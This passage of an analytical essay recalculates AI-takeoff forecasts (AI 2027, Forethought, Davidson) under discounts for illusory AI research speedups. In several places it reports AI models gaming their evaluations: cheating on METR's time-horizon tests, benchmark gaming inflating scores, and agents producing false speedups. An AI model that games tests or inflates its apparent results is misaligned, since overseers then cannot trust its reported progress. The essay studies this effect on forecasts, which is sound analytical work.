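Sampling could remove much of the human bottleneck. In the earlier example, if people checked only a tenth of the results and automated tests handled the rest with almost no labor, the project would go 25 times faster instead of 7.7. But when someone checking the sample doubts that a gain will hold up in a full-size model, the company still needs the compute to test it.

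## How far a discount moves the dates

If half of the speedup from AI turned out to be false, the AI 2027 takeoff would take only about nine months longer. A false share that kept growing could add much more time, and in some models it would end the acceleration altogether. The recalculated figures that follow are simple arithmetic on published estimates, not reruns of the forecasters' simulations, and the forecasters haven't endorsed them.

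### Halving the speedup after automation

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the human-only years for each step by a multiplier that rises along the way. Suppose it rises from m₁ to m₂ by the same percentage with each equal amount of progress. Then:

calendar years = human-only years × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take people 4 years. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during that step, so the step takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04)/1.609, or 0.40 calendar years. If only half of each multiplier's excess over 1 is real (d = 0.5), the multiplier rises from 3 to 13 and the step takes 0.70 years.

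| Step | Published multipliers | Calendar years | Multipliers with half the excess | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 3 to 13 | 0.70 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 13 to 125.5 | 0.58 |
| Superintelligent researcher to artificial superintelligence | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 125.5 to 1,000.5 | 0.32 |
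| Total (before rounding) | | 0.85 | | 1.60 |

The delay is short because the multipliers are large. Halving a multiplier of 250 roughly doubles the research time, but that only turns two months into four. The whole takeoff would last 2.9 years if a quarter of the excess were real, and 5.8 years if a tenth were. It would last about a decade only if 95% of the speedup were false at every stage.

A discount that applied only to the first milestone would hardly change the dates. If the superhuman coder made research 3 times faster instead of 5, but the later multipliers were right, takeoff would take two months longer.

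Even without a discount, the published simulation gives a median date for artificial superintelligence of April 2028, which is 13 months after the superhuman coder, compared with a little over 10 months in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15% chance that the first step takes no time, which lowers that step's median from 0.40 years to about 0.3 and shortens the takeoff. A larger effect lengthens it. The possible lengths of each step have a long tail of very slow outcomes, and the median of the total is then usually longer than the sum of the medians, because one slow step is enough to make the whole takeoff slow.

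The discount should affect the simulation about as much as it affects the table. Halving the excess makes each step 1.76 to 2 times as long, however many human-only years the step requires. The simulation's median of 13 months would therefore become 23 to 26 months, which would move superintelligence from April 2028 to between February and May 2029.

This is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, whose 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. It's also smaller than one disagreement among the forecasters. FutureSearch's professional forecasters put the first two steps at about 0.55 years and 1 year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland put them at 0.3 years each. The two steps together therefore take about 11 months longer in FutureSearch's estimates, compared with the seven months added by halving the excess.

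FutureSearch may already have applied a heavy discount. Its three forecasters thought people would need only 11.5 years for the second step, fewer than the 19 in the main forecast, yet they expected it to take longer on the calendar. Dividing 11.5 years by their calendar estimate of 1 year gives an average speedup of about 12, compared with 64 for the main forecast. This comparison is rough because medians from separate questions don't divide neatly, but it suggests that the FutureSearch group expected less than a fifth of the main forecast's excess speedup. There's no way to tell how much of the difference came from concern about false gains.

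### Overstated progress before automation

For dates before automation, the calculation is even simpler. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate and today's value is too high, the forecast is early by the number of doublings in the overstatement:

delay = doubling time × log₂(overstatement)

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that the excess of coding uplift over 1 doubles every 5 months. If today's excess is overstated twofold, any given level of uplift arrives 5 months later than he expects, and if it's overstated fourfold, 10 months later. The discount has to apply to the excess, so a claimed uplift of 2 with a twofold overstatement is really 1.5. Halving the whole uplift would give 1, which would mean that AI wasn't helping at all and there was nothing to extrapolate.

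Even a very pessimistic starting point moves the date by less than two years. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If that were the true uplift, an estimate of 2 would overstate the gain above 1 by a factor of 25 (1 instead of 0.04). Reaching an uplift of 20, his requirement for an automated coder, would then take about 44 months instead of 21.

All of this assumes that the trend is real and only its current level is wrong. An error in the trend is worse. Suppose the share of the apparent excess that is real falls by half every so many months, perhaps because AI output gets harder to check. Then:

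1 / real doubling time = 1 / apparent doubling time − 1 / halving time of the real share

If the apparent excess doubles every 5 months and the real share halves every 15, the real excess doubles every 7.5 months. From the same starting uplift of 2, the automated coder is then 32 months away instead of 21. If the real share halves every 10 months, the wait is 42 months. If it halves every 5 months, real uplift never rises, although the surveys would still show the apparent excess doubling every 5 months.

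The way cheating is counted also shifts forecasts based on time horizons. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. The gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months at a doubling time of 4 months. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and a forecaster who uses that figure would predict dates about 11 months earlier than one who uses 11.3 hours.

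The 18-month delay applies only to forecasts that counted cheating as success. Forecasts based on METR's usual scoring already include this correction.

The error stays at 18 months only if every model in the trend cheated to the same extent. Suppose the real horizon doubled six times in two years, but only the newest model cheated, inflating the last measurement by 4.6 doublings. A line from the first point to the last would show a doubling every 2.3 months. For a target ten real doublings away (about six years of full-time work, starting from 11.3 hours), the forecaster would expect to wait 12 months when the true wait was 40, so the error would grow from 18 months to 28.

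In practice, forecasters fit trends to many models, so a single bad measurement would shift the trend less than it does in this example. But the example shows why cheating that recently became common deserves more attention than cheating that was always there.

### A higher bar for self-sustaining acceleration

The economists' condition concerns the strength of the loop rather than a date, so a discount raises the measured response needed to meet it. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% more research effort per ECI point. If only half of the measured response is real, the measured value has to reach about 31%. The engineers' reports imply 9% at most, so the real response would be a little over 4%. The loop would then have 28% of the strength it needs, compared with 56% without the discount.

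How long a discount delays an acceleration depends on how quickly the response is rising. In the earlier example where almost all of the uplift came from Claude's last 8 index points, the response rose from 2% per point over the first 8 points to 15% per point over the last 8. That's almost three doublings, so halving the response would delay Anthropic by less than 3 index points, or two to three months at Claude's recent pace. If the response weren't rising at all, the same halving would permanently prevent acceleration in a loop that would otherwise have been just above the threshold, but it wouldn't change the date for a loop that was already below it. Nobody has measured the trend well enough to tell which case applies.

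Unlike inflated uplift, benchmark inflation cancels out of the condition if it raises every model's score by the same factor. Doubling every score would turn the 6.5 into 13 and the 8.7% into 4.3%, so their product would stay at 0.56.

The inflation doesn't cancel if it affects only recent models. The 6.5 comes from how scores have risen with training compute across many models, while the 9% comes from the 16 points that Claude gained after February 2025. If 4 of those points were inflation, the engineers' fourfold uplift would have come from 12 real points, or 11.6% per point, and the loop's strength would be 0.75. If 7 were inflation, the uplift would be 15.4% per point and the loop would be at the threshold.

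Gaming benchmarks can therefore make self-improvement look weaker than it is, whereas most skeptics expect the opposite. If the models improved less than their scores suggest and still made engineers four times as productive, each real improvement must have raised productivity by more than it seemed to.

But the two errors could also offset each other. If 7 of the points were false and the true uplift was 2 instead of 4, the response would be 7.7% per point and the loop's strength would be 0.50, which is close to the original estimate. A forecaster who corrects only the benchmark scores or only the survey answers can end up further from the truth than one who corrects neither.

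The condition is easier to meet if AI also pays for its own growth, because the economic loops in Cunningham and colleagues' extended model count toward the same threshold of 1. With the algorithmic loop at 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute 0.44, or 0.72 if half of the measured response is false. Revenue is harder to fake than a benchmark score, so friction should weaken most of the economic loops less than the algorithmic one. But some of the revenue funds research, and false gains would reduce what that money buys.

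### When a loss grows

A growing loss is not always worse than a constant one. In the AI 2027 forecast, suppose the false share of the excess speedup is 20% for the superhuman coder and rises to 40%, 60% and then 80% for artificial superintelligence. The formula above then gives a takeoff of 1.60 years, which is the same, to the nearest week, as if half of the excess were false throughout.

The result is so mild because the forecast fixes in advance how many years each step would take with human-only research. A loss can lower the multiplier without adding to those years. Even a total loss of the speedup would only slow research to the human pace, at which the three steps would take 118 years.

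A growing loss could still cause a long delay in this forecast if it stopped the multiplier from rising. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to level off eventually, but say the story would be basically the same if it did so at 1,000. A ceiling of 1,000 would indeed add only about three days. A ceiling of 250 would stretch takeoff from 10 months to 13. But with a ceiling of 25, the multiplier for the superhuman researcher, takeoff would last five years, and with a ceiling of 5 it would last almost 24. The loss therefore matters a lot in this forecast if it leaves AI researchers barely more useful than AI coders, and very little if it starts to limit the multiplier only after that.

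Models with a feedback loop behave differently, because a weaker AI also does less of the research needed to build its successor. In these models, progress accelerates if r, the return to research effort, is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* illustrates this with human population growth, where more people could grow more food and think of better ways to farm. The population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

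If a share f of each apparent doubling in software quality is false, r falls to r × (1 − f), and progress keeps accelerating only while:

f < 1 − 1/r

A constant false share below this limit slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. If the share grows, the acceleration stops as soon as the share passes the limit.

The table compares the two, assuming that r is 2, hardware is fixed, and the first doubling would take six months if none of the progress were false. In the last column, 10% of the first doubling is false, 20% of the second, and so on.

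| Real doubling in software quality | Months with no loss | Months with 25% always false | Months with a false share that rises by 10 points each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 7th | 0.8 | 2.1 | 14.8 |
| 8th | 0.5 | 1.7 | 48.8 |

With a constant loss of 25%, the eight doublings take just under three years instead of 19 months. With the growing loss, they take more than eight years, the ninth doubling takes another 71 years, and the tenth never happens.

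The early rows are worrying for anyone forecasting from data. After three doublings, the company with the growing loss is almost three months ahead of the one with the constant loss, and at both companies each doubling has come faster than the last. A forecaster who estimated a single discount at that point would fit the data so far reasonably well but miss that one of the companies was about to stall.

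A growing loss doesn't by itself stop the acceleration, though. If the false share rose to 40% and stayed there, each doubling would still take about 11% less time than the one before. The loss can also shrink. The agents that Srikanth and colleagues selected on hidden scores produced fewer false speedups than the original agent. If the false share in the example started at 60% and fell by 10 percentage points with each doubling, the first five doublings would take about 19, 17, 13, 10 and 7 months. After the first doubling, the loop would look too weak to sustain itself.

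The limit on f also falls as research gets harder. Forethought expects returns to diminish more steeply eventually, which would lower r. If r fell from 2 to 1.5, the largest false share that still allowed acceleration would drop from a half to a third. If r were 1.2, the growing loss in the example would exceed the limit by the second doubling.

Skeptics' reasons for expecting a growing loss are often reasons to expect a falling r instead. For example, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task is getting more expensive to solve as the cost of scaling rises. Like most of the weakness Naam describes, that is a reason to lower r but not to raise f. The essay also says that many benchmarks don't correlate with valuable tasks, which is a reason to raise f.

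### A speedup without a runaway loop

Progress that stops accelerating is still faster than it was before the acceleration. Greenblatt, whose rule Kwa uses to allow for limited compute, has argued that automating AI research would speed up AI progress even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. A company that replaced its research staff with a much larger and faster AI workforce would speed up immediately, and each improvement would still lead to some further ones before the effect faded.

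Suppose r is 0.7, so that each doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the last, and automation makes research 9 times as fast at first. If efficiency normally triples every year and compute for research stays fixed, the company makes 3.5 years' worth of ordinary software progress in the first year, 1.3 years' worth in the second, and 0.8 in the third.

If half of the initial excess is false, research starts out 5 times as fast. The company then makes 2.6 years' worth of progress in the first year, 1.1 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The discount reduces its progress by almost a year at the start and very little afterwards, because a company that has moved more slowly still has the easier improvements left to find.

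The initial factor of 9 is an assumption, and it probably overstates how abrupt the change will be. Companies already use AI for much of their research, so part of the jump will have happened before the last human task is automated. The change from the year before full automation to the year after would therefore be smaller than the change measured against a world without AI.

Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, estimates the speedup with compute still growing. He credits Greenblatt with the point and identifies two sources of extra speed. The first is that the AI workforce grows with the company's compute, both in numbers and in skill, which is faster than companies can hire people. How much this helps depends on labor's share in research. The second is the fading feedback loop, which multiplies the pace of progress by:

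1 / (1 − r_cog)

r_cog is the return to cognitive work alone, and progress accelerates if r_cog is above 1. With Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. He assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, so overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

If half of the software progress above the ordinary rate is false, the software speedup falls from 3.3 to 2.15 and the overall speedup to about 1.6. Four years of ordinary progress would then take two and a half years instead of a little under two, a delay of eight months.

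The result is much more sensitive if friction weakens the feedback itself. Halving r_cog from 0.6 reduces the loop's multiplier on progress from 2.5 to 1.4, while halving it from 0.9 reduces the multiplier from 10 to 1.8. This kind of friction therefore slows progress most when the loop is just below the threshold for runaway growth.

An overall speedup of 2.1 is large, but people who doubt an explosion might accept a figure close to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Davidson's estimate falls short of a tripling even though it assumes complete automation.

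In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to support a large jump. They imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect many fast automated researchers to make much more.

The argument has some force against people who say that compute is all that matters. But slowing researchers down can hurt a company much more than speeding them up would help. Suppose research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, and each takes half of the time. If the researchers worked ten times more slowly, the company would go at 18% of its old speed. If they worked ten times faster, it would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. The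 thought experiment shows that researchers matter now, but it can't show how many more of them a company could use before it ran out of compute for their experiments.

It also assumes that the automated researchers are as reliable as the people they replace. If they aren't, their number overstates how much research they can do. But half a million agents would still be a very large workforce even if half their results were false, so a constant discount has little effect on any argument that starts from very abundant labor.

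### The delays side by side

Some of these delays can be added together. A forecaster who thinks that today's uplift is overstated twofold and that half of the later speedup is false should add 5 months to the period before the automated coder and about 9 months to the period after it. Corrections to uplift and to time horizons can't be added together, because the two are alternative ways to estimate the same date.

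| Type of discount | Size | Source of the starting figures | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss after automation | Half of the excess speedup | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Takeoff lasts 1.6 years instead of 0.85 |
| Constant loss after automation | Nine tenths of the excess speedup | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Takeoff lasts 5.8 years |
| Multiplier stops rising | Ceiling of 25 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Takeoff lasts 5 years |
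| Uplift overstated by a constant factor | Twofold or fourfold | Kokotajlo's August medians | Automated coder 5 or 10 months later |
| Uplift increasingly overstated | Real share halves every 10 months | Kokotajlo's August medians | Automated coder 21 months later |
| Cheating counted as success | At least 24-fold | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 18 months later |
| Research response overstated | Twofold | Cunningham and colleagues | Required measured response rises from 15% to 31% per ECI point; the delay depends on how fast the response is rising |
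| Benchmark inflation in recent models only | 7 of Claude's last 16 ECI points | Cunningham and colleagues | Threshold reached already, if the fourfold uplift is real |
| Constant false share in a feedback loop | 25% of each doubling, with r = 2 | Forethought's model | Eight doublings take 2.9 years instead of 1.6 |
| Growing false share in a feedback loop | 10% more of each doubling, with r = 2 | Forethought's model | Eight doublings take 8.4 years, and progress then almost stops |
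| Constant loss without a runaway loop | Half of the excess in software progress | Davidson | Four years' worth of progress takes 8 months longer |
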